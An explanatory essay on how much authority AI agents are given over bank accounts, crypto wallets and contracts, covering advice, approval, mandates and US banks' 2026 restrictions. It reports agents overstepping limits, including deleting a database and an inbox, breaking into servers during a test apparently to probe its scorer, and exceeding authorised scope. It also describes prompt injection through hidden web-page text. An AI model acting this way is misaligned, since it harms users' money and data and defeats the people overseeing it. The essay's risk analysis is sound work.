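# Separating Advice from Execution When AI Agents Have Access to Bank Accounts, Crypto Wallets and Contracts

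## The levels of authority an agent can hold over money and contracts

An AI agent is a software system that contains one or more AI models and acts at a user's request in an environment such as a web browser or a bank's payment service. This definition closely follows the wording in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). An agent acts through tools, which are functions the model can call to do things like read an account balance or submit a payment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), tools let an agent make plans and pursue goals with much less help or oversight from people. Tools also separate an agent from a plain chatbot. A language model can describe investment strategies, while an agent can place the trades (*How are AI agents used?*, 2026).

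A user cannot tell from the word "agent" whether software will ask for approval before it makes a payment. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. OpenAI's refers to "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and Anthropic's to language models that direct their own processes and tool use, but neither specifies who must approve which actions. The EU's AI Act has no legal definition of an agent, and its definition of an AI system covers both software that needs a person's confirmation for every action and software that needs none, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains. Lassiter and Bent also cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their own role. Some hesitated to type a prompt at all because they did not know how far the agent would go.

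### Five levels and $10,000 of idle cash

It is more useful to sort agents by what they can bring about. Suppose a person has $10,000 in a checking account and no plans for it. US checking accounts pay 0.1 percent on average, and an agent could move the money to accounts that pay between 3.3 and 5 percent. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) gives these rates, drawing on a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm. Over a year, the money would earn about $10 in the checking account and $330 to $500 in the others. The agent's authority over this money can stop at any of five points.

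1. Reading. The agent sees the balance and the past transactions, and can report that the $10,000 has sat untouched since spring.
2. Recommending. The agent compares accounts and names one. The person opens it and moves the money, or doesn't.
3. Preparing. The agent fills in the transfer, with payee, amount and date. The person only has to log in and send it.
4. Executing after approval. The agent shows the person this one transfer, waits for a yes, and sends the money itself.
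5. Executing under a mandate. The person has agreed in advance that, say, the agent may move anything above $4,000 into a named savings account at the end of each month. The agent does so, and the person learns of it afterwards.

An agent with advisory authority can read and recommend, but it cannot carry anything out. To execute, it needs executive authority, which is the power to make binding changes. It can execute under per-action approval, where the person must agree to each specific action, or under a mandate, which is a recorded grant of authority with limits, an end date and a way to withdraw it.

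An agent that prepares a payment and one that executes it after approval look alike on a phone, since the person taps a button in both cases, but only the second agent has the power to pay. The first has no working payment tool, so no money moves if the person does nothing or the agent malfunctions. The second does have one, so something must prevent it from paying until the person agrees. If the only safeguard is the model's own instructions, a malfunction is enough to make the agent pay without asking.

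Feng and colleagues distinguish between agency and autonomy. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, so an agent with few tools has little of it. Autonomy is the extent to which the designers let the agent operate without the user's involvement. A program that checks savings rates every night without asking, but cannot move the money, has a lot of autonomy and little agency. Giving that program a payment tool would add agency. Replacing per-action approval with a mandate adds only autonomy, because the payment tool can stay the same while a person no longer reviews each payment beforehand.

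A better model therefore does not need a higher level of authority. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) illustrates this with a lending agent. If the agent only summarises an applicant's file, a human reviewer still makes the decision. The lender could authorise the same agent, running the same model, to refuse the loan, but it must then be able to explain the refusal later and show how it came about.

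### Why preparation is the unclear middle

An unsent transfer form commits nobody to anything, so in that respect preparing one is still advice. But the agent has already chosen the receiving bank, the amount and the date. Suppose the person has a $3,000 card bill due on Friday and the agent fills in the form for the full $10,000. If the agent had only recommended moving some of the money into savings, the person would have had to decide how much. With the finished form, the person has to notice that the amount is wrong, which is probably harder.

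Feng and colleagues describe the same shift in an agent that writes reports. At their third level, the agent may ask the user what the report should look like. At the fourth, it picks a format and asks the user only to confirm it, offering alternatives if the user says no. They worry that this confirmation could become "meaningless rubber stamping," but they leave the question open and don't test how often users simply accept.

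A recital in EU investment law, reproduced in the glossary entry *Investment advice*, treats acts preparatory to an investment service as an integral part of that service. The recital concerns investment firms, and its example is generic advice given beforehand, so it does not directly cover an agent on a customer's phone. The reasoning still applies, because an agent that cannot make payments can still influence where $10,000 goes if the person is too tired to check what it has prepared. The problem is worse with an unsigned token transfer or a contract that lacks only a signature, because there is more to read and less of it is in plain language.

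### How other scales divide the same ground

Feng and colleagues place agents on a scale according to which of five roles the user plays. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle, lacks a password or needs sign-off on something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed products, uses these roles when deciding which systems count as agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading agents that organisations build for themselves, also adopts them.

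The Mills Review, which Sheldon Mills conducted for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), applied these five user roles to retail finance. Its advice to the regulator is not binding. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) gives a banking example for each role. The AI explains account features to an operator, compares savings products with a collaborator, and builds a switching plan and asks a consultant for preferences. It prepares a transfer for an approver. For an observer, it executes approved actions and keeps a log.

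The Review uses "consultant" for two nearly opposite arrangements. In its executive summary, the consultant is the AI: "AI compares options and recommends, while the human decides." In the body, as in Feng and colleagues' original, the consultant is the human and the AI leads. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, the agent clearly leads and consults the user. The executive summary's slip may come from an older scale, the "Levels of AGI" by Morris and colleagues, which has a category of "AI as a consultant". A bank that wrote "consultant-level access" into its terms would have to specify who consults whom.

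The meaning of "observer" has also changed. On Feng and colleagues' original scale, an observer can influence the agent only by shutting it off, whereas Mills's observer sets boundaries in advance and the agent acts within them. A mandate fits Mills's definition. On the original scale, it falls somewhere between observer and approver, because an approver may list beforehand which actions need a sign-off.

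*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, meaning trade in which agents negotiate, buy and pay, uses fewer categories. It classes a chatbot that gives financial advice but cannot execute anything as an advisory agent, and a trading tool that requires human confirmation as a co-pilot system. An autonomous financial agent holds assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions independently, deals with outside systems such as exchanges, and does not need human approval for each transaction. Trading bots that follow fixed rules fall outside all of these categories. By this definition, an agent that plans its own sweeps of idle cash is autonomous even under a narrow mandate, because no human approves each transfer.

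| Level of authority | User's role in Feng and colleagues | User's role in Mills | Type in Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Operator | Operator | Advisory agent |
| Recommending | Operator or collaborator | Collaborator, or "consultant" as the summary uses it | Advisory agent |
| Preparing | No fixed place | Consultant or approver | Advisory agent or co-pilot system |
| Executing after approval | Approver, if transfers are on the list for sign-off | Approver | Co-pilot system |
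| Executing under a mandate | Between approver and observer | Observer | Autonomous financial agent |

The roles match the levels only loosely, because the roles describe who leads the work and the levels describe what the agent can do with the money. An agent may lead an entire search for a better savings account with only read access. Mandates also vary widely, from "move the surplus to this account" to "look after my savings." Mao and colleagues grade them: a supervised agent executes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, a delegated agent executes a broad range of transactions under periodic review, and a fully autonomous agent manages a whole portfolio toward goals that a person has set.

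### Three human precedents

People have long let other people handle their money, and the rules for doing so already contain most of these lines.

Brokers are the closest case. Under FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a rule of the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, a broker may use discretion in a customer's account only after the customer has authorised a named person in writing and the firm has accepted the account in writing. The firm must then promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and frequently review the account for trades that are excessive in size or frequency given the customer's means. The rule separates recommending a trade from deciding on it because a broker who decides, and who earns a commission on every trade, has a motive to trade too much. It exempts one small kind of mandate from these formalities. A customer who orders a definite amount of a specified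 security may leave the price and time to the broker, but normally only until the end of the business day.

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, makes the same division in its definitions, which are reproduced in *Article 4 Definitions* on the website of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. Investment advice is a personal recommendation to a client. Executing orders means buying or selling on the client's behalf. Portfolio management means managing the client's holdings at the firm's discretion, under a mandate from the client. Both sets of rules concern securities and similar instruments, so they don't cover a transfer from checking to ordinary savings, but their structure is useful here.

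Companies have one person initiate a payment and another approve it. First National Bank Alaska's *What is dual control?* states this rule for wires and for ACH payments, the ordinary electronic transfers between US banks. HomeTrust Bank's *Dual Controls Reduce Risk Of Corporate Fraud* argues that a thief with a stolen login, a dishonest employee or a processing error then has to get past a second person. Public bodies follow the same principle, and the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards* lists segregation of duties among the basic controls.

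This split does not cover every payment, though. According to South Shore Bank's *Payments Approval*, the bank requires a second approval only at or above a threshold, and drops the requirement when nobody else at the business can approve. Most households also lack a second approver. In principle, an agent could initiate payments for the person to approve, as long as the agent cannot also approve them. A WCCB brochure for business account holders lists dual authorisation "through different access devices" as an extra layer of security. Using a separate device matters more when the initiator is software that may be running on the user's own phone.

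A power of attorney is a document in which one person lets another act in their name. It separates owning money from the power to move it, so that someone can pay the bills while the owner is ill or abroad. Open Exam Prep's *Special Account Situations* (2026), a study guide on brokerage accounts, gives the usual rules: the grant must be in writing, it ends at death, and a "durable" one survives the owner's incapacity. Software does not stop by itself when the authority behind it ends, so a monthly sweep of idle cash would keep running after the owner's death unless someone had programmed it to stop.

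### What the agent's access permits

An agent's level of authority depends on its access, regardless of what the user has told it to do. *How are AI agents used?* gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user turns on a dedicated tool, gives a browser tool the login, or gives a code tool an API token, a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password. An agent can reach a bank account by similar routes, which give it very different amounts of power.

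Credential sharing means that the user gives the agent their own username and password. The bank's systems then cannot distinguish the agent from the customer, and the agent has all the customer's permissions. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) makes this point in explaining why large US banks moved against such logins in October 2026. Even if the user types "only look at my balance" and the agent complies, the agent still holds executive authority over the $10,000 and everything else the login opens.

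Scoped access uses a separate permission that allows only named operations. The idea is older than AI agents. In 2020 JPMorgan told finance apps to stop collecting customers' passwords. According to Reuters' *JPMorgan sets July deadline for fintechs to sign new data access deals*, a password gave an app access to all of a customer's financial data, while the replacement, a programmed connection known as an API, gave access only to the account information the customer had authorised. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that approved apps can now fetch balances and transaction histories but cannot transfer anything.

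An agent's permissions have to limit what it can do, because the type of connection does not guarantee a limit. Charles Schwab, a US broker, plans to connect outside agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI applications to tools. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that the protocol does not make connections read-only, and that it would be Schwab's own permissions that stop an agent from moving money.

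Access matters this much because a stranger can direct an agent through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads. A web page that compares savings rates might contain a line, in white text on a white background, telling any AI reader to use a particular account number. An agent that can only recommend might then praise the wrong bank. One that can prepare transfers might enter the wrong payee in the form, which the person could catch or miss. One with executive authority might send the money. Mao and colleagues cite an unauthorised trade triggered by an injected prompt as one way a weakness in the language model becomes a financial loss.

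### Bank money, tokens and contracts

The harm from a wrong action also depends on what the agent acted on. If the agent had sent the $10,000 to the person's own savings account by mistake, the person could usually send it back the next day. Even a payment to a stranger can sometimes be recovered, because a bank can ask the receiving bank to return a transfer, and a card issuer can reverse a charge that the customer disputes. Neither is certain to work, but acting quickly improves the chances.

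Tokens sit on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single bank runs. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, usually nobody can undo it, and the sender has to rely on the recipient to return the money. There are exceptions, because the issuers of some tokens can freeze them. A mistake that a bank could fix after an afternoon of phone calls can therefore lose the whole sum in a crypto wallet. Mao and colleagues complain that research on the security of language models often treats finance as one more application and ignores this irreversibility.

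A contract can create obligations that last long after the agent signs it. Suppose the agent puts the $10,000 into a two-year fixed deposit in the user's name. The money is safe and earns interest, but the user has agreed to leave it there and can withdraw it early only if the bank consents or the terms allow it, perhaps with a penalty. A subscription or a lease adds monthly payments. Under the legal rule of apparent authority, the user may even be bound by terms the agent had no permission to accept, if the user's own conduct led the other side to believe the agent had permission. The account balance may not change on the day of signing, so a user who watches only the balance may not notice the new commitment.

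## Deciding whether the agent may execute at all

A bank, a developer or a user can prevent most of these losses by never giving the agent a working payment or signing tool, so that it can only advise and prepare. The alternatives are to require approval for each action or to let the agent execute under a mandate. In autumn 2026, US firms were divided among these three approaches. JPMorgan limited outside agents to read-only access, Bank of America's chief executive wanted a person to approve money leaving an account, and the broker Robinhood let customers' agents trade on their own.

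### How much of the gain needs execution

Moving the idle $10,000 would raise its yearly interest from $10 to between $330 and $500, a gain of $320 to $490 before tax, whether the agent or the person sends the transfer. If the agent only recommends a better account and the person opens it that afternoon, the person gets nearly all of that gain. Each month of delay costs about $27 to $41. A person who waits three months still gets three quarters of the first year's gain, but gets none of it if they never move the money.

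So the value of execution depends mostly on how many people would ignore good advice. If, for illustration, one person in four acts on a recommendation straight away and the others never do, the average gain from advice is $80 to $122 a year, while a mandate would deliver the full $320 to $490. Per-action approval should come much closer to the mandate's gain, since the person only has to say yes once, but any specific figure would be a guess.

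After the first move, there is less to gain from moving the money again. An agent that keeps searching and finds an account paying 0.3 percentage points more adds $30 a year on $10,000. Repeated execution is worth more to a household whose surplus builds up every month, because otherwise the household would have to act on the advice twelve times a year.

These sums also show how safe an agent has to be. Suppose approval captures 90 percent of the gain and a mandate captures all of it. The mandate then adds $32 to $49 a year, which is worth having only if the added risk of permanently losing the whole $10,000 is below roughly 1 in 300 to 1 in 200 a year. For a person who would otherwise do nothing, the mandate adds the full gain, and the break-even risk rises to between 1 in 31 and 1 in 20. Most people should insist on a far lower risk than that, since losing $10,000 hurts much more than missing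 $400 of interest. Still, an agent that is too risky for an attentive saver can be acceptable for somebody who never looks at the account.

### Advice only, and what the US banks did

The best argument for limiting an agent to advice is that a wrong recommendation does no harm until somebody follows it. "There's really no undo button on a wire transfer," Danny Lohrfink, cofounder of Wealth.com, told The Daily Upside in *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*. He thinks AI should inform financial decisions but not carry them out unsupervised. A read-only agent can still leak what it sees, as another executive pointed out in the same article, but it cannot send money even if a malicious web page tricks it.

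Large US banks adopted roughly this position within a few weeks of Meta's September 2026 release of Muse, a personal assistant that can fill in forms and make purchases. The banks' measures differed more than the headlines suggested.

| Institution | Date in 2026 | Position on outside agents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October, earnings call | Blocks them from acting in retail customers' accounts | Reading data through connectors such as Plaid |
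| Bank of America | 14 October, CNBC interview | Limits their access while it works out who is liable for payments | Reading balances through authorised connectors |
| Citi | 16 October, statement; new terms in November | Does not permit them to log in or transact | Limited reading through certain open banking providers |
| Charles Schwab | 16 October, Bloomberg interview | Blocks unauthorised agents that try to move money | Reading and research, through connections it is still building |
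| Morgan Stanley | 22 October, press reports | Blocks them, according to unnamed sources | Not reported |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November, new terms take effect | No general block; may block certain tools | Use at the customer's own risk |

JPMorgan has taken the clearest position by blocking outside AI agents from customer accounts. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that they were "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. The bank confirmed the same day that the block was already in place. Agents can still read some data when a service that connects apps to bank accounts, such as Plaid, holds the customer's credentials. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) adds that the bank has set no date for letting agents do more.

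Schwab blocks AI agents, and its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said he gets a weekly report that shows ten to twenty blocks for the major agents. Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* gives his reason: "We can't control it, the client can't control it". He takes the low count as a sign that people are not ready to trust AI with their accounts, but it could also mean that few customers have tried yet.

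Press accounts conflict over which banks blocked agents and which only changed their terms. National Law Review counts four hard blocks, but its table lists only JPMorgan, Schwab and Citi, with Wells Fargo as the exception. PYMNTS includes Bank of America as the fourth. According to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, Axios named Wells Fargo among the banks responding to the risk from outside agents, which readers could easily mistake for a block. Under the milder terms announced in Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank may treat an agent's requests as the customer's own and reserves the right to restrict or block certain tools.

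Citi's October statement rules out third-party agents logging in, but the *Citi Online User Agreement* (Citi, 2026) only "cautions" customers against using them and sets out what follows if they do, including that Citi may cut the agent off without notice. The agreement separately forbids customers to give their password to "any other person", and leaves open whether software counts as one. Citi's definition of an AI agent includes software that takes "non-autonomous" action, so the caution applies even to a tool that logs in only to read a balance. It does not apply to agents that Citi itself provides. This wording suggests that Citi is more concerned with whose agent it is and how it gets in than with whether it advises or executes.

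Sources also disagree on when JPMorgan's new terms take effect. More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* gives 27 October, while National Law Review gives 1 January 2027. The block was in force before either date, so the disagreement doesn't affect it.

Smaller banks vary too. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* reports that PNC's agreement, effective in December, prohibits outside agents from making transactions without PNC's specific permission, while Ally tells customers that they are responsible for what their AI services do. Several of the larger banks have similar liability terms, which let a bank refuse to pay for an agent's mistakes without denying the agent access.

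AI companies also moved towards read-only access in November 2026. Google added a read-only feature to its Gemini assistant, through Google Wallet, that analyses spending and tracks payments. Anthropic had launched a similar tool earlier that month. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* presents these tools as a retreat from the wider access that customers had been giving agents. The tools make it more practical to limit an agent to advice, because users no longer have to hand over a password to get an analysis of their account.

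### The security argument and the $47 billion

Banks have an interest in keeping idle money where it is. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, 16 percent of their liabilities, according to estimates by Apollo's chief economist reported by The Paypers. Paying 3 percent on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. Moving cash takes effort, and Lohrfink says this "friction keeps money sitting", which lets the bank lend it out at higher rates.

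This doesn't make the security argument wrong, and each argument needs its own test.

The security argument against credential sharing is strong. A shared login leaves no separate audit trail of what the agent did and, as National Law Review points out, defeats multi-factor authentication, the proof of identity that banks ask for in addition to a password. A bank with no cheap deposits to protect would have the same reason to object. Amazon has no such deposits and also blocks Muse, though it has its own commercial reasons to want people rather than software on its shopping pages.

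The objection to shared passwords is a weaker argument against letting an agent execute transactions at all. A bank could give the agent its own access, limited to transfers of up to $500 between the customer's own accounts, so the agent wouldn't need the customer's password. Prompt injection could still trigger a transfer within that limit, and the law on who pays for an agent's mistake is unsettled. But a thief would gain very little, because the transfers would be small and the money would stay in the customer's accounts.

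The banks also have little record of harm to point to. Axios reported that some agents had phoned bank call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. According to IBTimes UK, these reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said that the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. The security case rests on what agents could do. That is a legitimate reason for caution when a loss may be permanent, but the case should become easier to check as agents are used more.

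The $47 billion is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that the three banks end up paying 3 percent on every dollar. Depositors need some of that money for next week's bills, and a sensible agent would leave it alone. Whatever the banks lost would also go to their depositors. The economist's wider worry is that banks fund loans from low-interest deposits, so losing them would affect the whole financial system. That is a good reason for a central bank to watch how fast deposits move, but not for the owner of the $10,000 to accept 0.1 percent.

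The evidence is mixed on whether banks' interest in keeping deposits drove the restrictions. A bank that cared only about deposits would also want to stop agents from reading balances, since an agent needs little more than that to tell its user that a rival pays fifty times as much. The large banks allow reading, although JPMorgan had earlier moved to charge companies such as Plaid for the data. JPMorgan is also piloting its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to maximise the return. The bank evidently doesn't regard software that moves idle cash as unsafe in itself, but it may trust Smart Cash because it can inspect the tool and switch it off. A good test of the bank's motive would be whether Smart Cash ever sends money to a competitor that pays more.

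Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, which gives the banks some outside support. But regulators care about the funding of loans as well as about fraud, so their approval isn't evidence of which one motivated the banks.

David Sacks, a technology investor, read the Axios reports as mostly describing customers who had shared their logins so that agents could act for them, and he denied that this amounted to a cyberattack. Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026) quotes him as saying that banks should support agents that users direct. He pointed to American Express, whose connection to Muse lets a user grant, limit and revoke access, and called read-only permission a "sensible interim step". He seems right that read-only access should come first. The security argument justifies starting there and refusing shared logins now, but it does not justify refusing narrow transfer permissions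 indefinitely. If banks still offer none once the liability rules are clear, concern about losing deposits becomes the more likely explanation.

### A person approves each payment

Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, told CNBC on 14 October that the bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a human authorises money leaving an account. The bank also wants customers to be able to trace money that an agent has moved.

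Requiring the person's approval is arguably the best compromise. It removes nearly all of the effort that stops people from acting on advice, because the agent finds the account, fills in the transfer and sends it, but the person can still veto the transfer before the money moves. Consumers also want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase, according to PYMNTS.

Moynihan's formula is unclear about transfers between a customer's own accounts, which matters for idle cash. Moving money from checking to savings at the same bank takes it out of one account, but it stays with the customer and the bank. On a strict reading of "leaving an account", an agent would need approval for this, just as it would for a transfer to a stranger. One could reasonably let the agent move money to savings without asking and still require approval for the transfer to a stranger.

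Approval has two limits. The person may agree without reading, especially if the agent asks often, and the person has to be available. TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* gives the example of an agent that buys an item as soon as its price drops or it comes back into stock. If the agent needs approval for each action and the user is asleep, it misses the purchase. Savings rates rarely move so fast that a few hours matter, so waiting for approval costs next to nothing in the case of the $10,000.

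### Letting the agent act under a mandate

Mandates are for people who wouldn't otherwise act. Mills lists £300 billion in low-interest UK accounts and low switching rates among the long-standing weaknesses of retail finance, and only 9 percent of consumers use traditional financial advice. Each extra percentage point of interest on that money would earn savers £3 billion a year. Information about better accounts has been easy to find for years, so one more recommendation probably wouldn't move most of it. An agent that acts continuously within agreed limits doesn't need the user to make time for each decision.

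Ordinary banking software can follow a fixed rule, such as sweeping everything above $4,000 out of an account each month, without AI. An AI agent is useful when the task requires judgment, such as recognizing that a large bill is due and leaving more than $4,000 in the account, but it can also get that judgment wrong.

Mills doubts that full autonomy would fit current regulation or what the British public wants. He also raises a problem that no single user could see. If enough people delegated, agents seeking the best deal for each customer could move money continuously, which might change how firms price savings and insurance. If many of those agents relied on the same few models, they could make the same mistake at the same time.

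Robinhood, a broker, offers the most developed mandate available to ordinary US customers. The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card* describes a separate account in which a customer's agent can trade shares, using only the money the customer has deposited there. The customer is notified of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood also offers a virtual credit card with a spending limit. The customer can choose whether the agent must ask before each purchase, so the card offers both per-action approval and a mandate. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that by 29 September 2026 Robinhood was making agents available to millions of users, with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models.

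This arrangement limits the damage from a bad decision but doesn't make bad decisions less likely. A customer who deposits $1,000 can lose all of it, but the agent cannot access the rest of their portfolio. Robinhood warns in its risk disclosures, quoted in The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, that AI-driven strategies can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time." The user is responsible for every trade, including those the agent made without asking.

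Robinhood shows that a financial firm can give outside agents access without sharing passwords. It is weaker support for the argument from inertia, because someone has to open the separate account and put money in, and the owners of the £300 billion have put off that kind of chore. Moving cash to an insured account with a higher rate is also almost certainly a gain, while an agent that trades shares may well leave its user poorer even if it follows every instruction.

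The public is less keen on delegation than on advice. In the Mills Review's survey of 5,026 UK adults, 36 percent said they would use an AI that makes recommendations, 30 percent one that asks permission each time it acts, and 20 percent one that acts on goals they had set. The gap between the first two is only six points, which suggests that many of those open to AI advice would also let it do the work if they kept the final say.

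People's willingness to use an arrangement doesn't show that it is safe. Mills found demand strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments, where choices feel complex or the stakes are high. People may want the most help where they are least able to notice a mistake. About 26 percent also trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few realise that the formal routes to compensation won't apply.

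### Whether models stay within their authority

A mandate restrains an agent only to the extent that the agent follows it, unless something outside the model enforces the limits. Evidence from 2026 gives reason to doubt that leading models reliably stay within what people have authorised.

Agents can cause damage in everyday use, without an attacker. Blaze Media recounts that a coding agent from Cursor deleted a company's database despite rules against destructive actions. An OpenClaw agent deleted the entire inbox of a Meta safety researcher who had asked it to manage the mail. Both agents had a legitimate job and a tool powerful enough to do damage, as does an agent with a payment tool.

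AI agents have also exceeded their authority in developers' own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates such models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

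The frequency can't be applied to payments. The Hugging Face agents were taking a test of hacking skill, which rewards breaking into things, and a monthly transfer to a named savings account offers no comparable incentive. GPT-6.1 Astra was never released to the public. Nobody has published a rate of unauthorised payments per thousand mandates, so there is nothing to compare with the break-even odds of 1 in 200 or 1 in 300.

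Still, an agent that treats a boundary as an obstacle to its task may well treat limits on a user's money the same way. If it is told to pay the rent on Friday and the checking account is short, it might draw on savings that the user has set aside for a tax bill and told it to leave alone. According to The Decoder, the 2026 report from FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, names a new risk area: agents that act without approval or go beyond what a user intended.

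A written instruction to the model should therefore not count as a limit on what the agent can do. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that a newer model can be more capable but less dependable about staying within its scope, so a user who was comfortable with last month's agent still knows little about its replacement. Whoever runs the agent should test each update before giving it the old version's authority.

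### When each answer is the better one

Advice alone is the right choice when the agent could execute only through the customer's own login. A gain of $320 to $490 a year doesn't justify giving the agent access to everything that login opens. Advice alone is also better for one-time decisions that are hard to reverse, such as moving a pension or fixing money for five years, because the agent would save very little time compared with the time the person should spend thinking. For the $10,000, it works well for anyone who will act on the advice. At a bank that allows only read-only tools, the agent can find the account, and the person can spend half an hour opening it and get nearly all of the gain.

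Per-action approval is better once the agent has separate, limited access and the user tends to put things off. It suits payments that involve a new payee or an unusual amount, if there are few enough for the user to read each one properly. It requires a user who can tell a right payment from a wrong one, and a block on unapproved payments that does not rely on the model's good behaviour. If the agent asks for approval forty times a week, the user has in effect granted it a mandate with no written limits, and would do better to write some.

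A mandate makes sense for small, frequent and recoverable actions whose correct outcome the user can describe in advance. A monthly sweep between two accounts in the same name is among the best cases, because the payee never changes, the money stays with its owner, and a mistake means a late bill or an overdraft fee. The case for a mandate is weaker for payments to outside payees, weaker still for share trading, and weakest for token transfers that can't be reversed. For these, the user should commit only what they could afford to lose, at least until someone has measured how often agents exceed their authority with real money.

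## Assigning decision rights action by action

One agent may need several levels of authority. A bakery owner would like an agent to pay the flour bill without asking, but wouldn't want it to sign a five-year lease without approval. Any single level would be too strict for the flour bill or too loose for the lease, so the owner has to choose a level for each kind of action.

### Listing what the agent can do

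The list should start from the agent's tools and permissions, because a list of jobs leaves out some of the actions the agent can take. "Pay the bills" is one job, but the payment tool may also let the agent add a payee, edit a payee's account number, set up a standing order and send money abroad. A list of jobs would omit editing account numbers because nobody planned for the agent to do it.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how financial firms could describe their agents, uses two lists for each agent, one of the classes of action it may take and one of the classes it may not. A firm's claim about its agent fails if the agent's permissions allow anything outside the first list, even if the agent has never used that permission. The bakery can apply the same test to its bank connection.

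Some actions will still be missing from the list, so the owner needs a default. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a suitable order of checks. Software blocks anything on a deny list, allows anything on an allow list, and sends everything else to a person. A forgotten action then interrupts the owner but moves no money. Categories can be too coarse, which blocks safe actions, or so fine that keeping them up to date becomes a burden, according to the same paper. It makes sense to split a category only where the decision would differ, such as between known and new suppliers but not between flour and sugar.

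### Five questions about each action

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven properties of a task that affect how to delegate it, such as its complexity and the resources it needs. For money and contracts, five questions matter most.

The owner should measure the size of an action by the whole commitment, including later payments. A subscription at $40 a month counts as $40 if the bakery can cancel at any time, but as $480 if the contract commits it to a full year.

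Who should decide on an action depends partly on who, if anyone, can undo it. The owner can reverse a transfer between the bakery's own accounts alone. Recovering an overpayment from a supplier takes the supplier's cooperation, which is likely if the supplier wants the next order. A stranger who receives money by mistake has no such reason to return it. Tomašev and colleagues class executing a financial trade as irreversible, along with deleting a database.

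Who should decide on an action depends partly on how easily someone can check it. The best checks compare the action with a record that the agent did not produce, such as a purchase order or a delivery note. No record can show whether a lease is a good one, because that depends on what the owner wants from the next five years.

Who should approve a payment depends partly on whether the recipient is new. A new payee has no history to compare with, and a thief's account will usually appear as one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that software can handle low-risk, reversible requests without a person, but keeps human review for novel and external actions, as well as high-impact and irreversible ones.

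Who may decide on an action should depend partly on whether it binds or harms anyone else. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, the person who delegates, the person harmed and the person who has to repair the damage are often different people. The person harmed often had no way of dealing with the agent. If the bakery's agent empties the account the day before payday, the employees go unpaid. The owner can accept a risk to their own money but has much less right to accept one for the staff.

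One bad answer should be enough to bring in a person, however good the other four are, because averaging the answers can hide a serious risk. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves that, under any weighted average, one system for reading financial documents can score higher overall than another while doing worse on a critical item. At the bakery, editing a supplier's account number looks harmless on average because it moves no money, takes ten seconds to undo and creates no obligation, but it can send next month's payment to a thief.

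### Three published schemes

Han sorts agents into four levels (assist, recommend, act with approval, act autonomously) and gives an example of each for five areas of finance. In trading, an agent at the first level retrieves market data, one at the second proposes trades, one at the third submits approved orders, and one at the fourth executes trades and adapts. The four levels correspond to reading, recommending, per-action approval and a mandate. Han has no separate level for preparation.

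Han argues that a lending agent with more authority requires more evidence, and the table extends this point to other areas of finance. Han's "Verifiability Gap" is the verification a decision requires minus the verification the firm can still provide afterwards, or zero if the firm can provide enough. In one credit experiment, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lending threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce the earlier refusal. The same could happen at the bakery if the agent pays an invoice on its own in March and the accountant queries it in September. The owner would need the invoice, the order and the rule the agent applied, because asking the agent again might produce a different answer.

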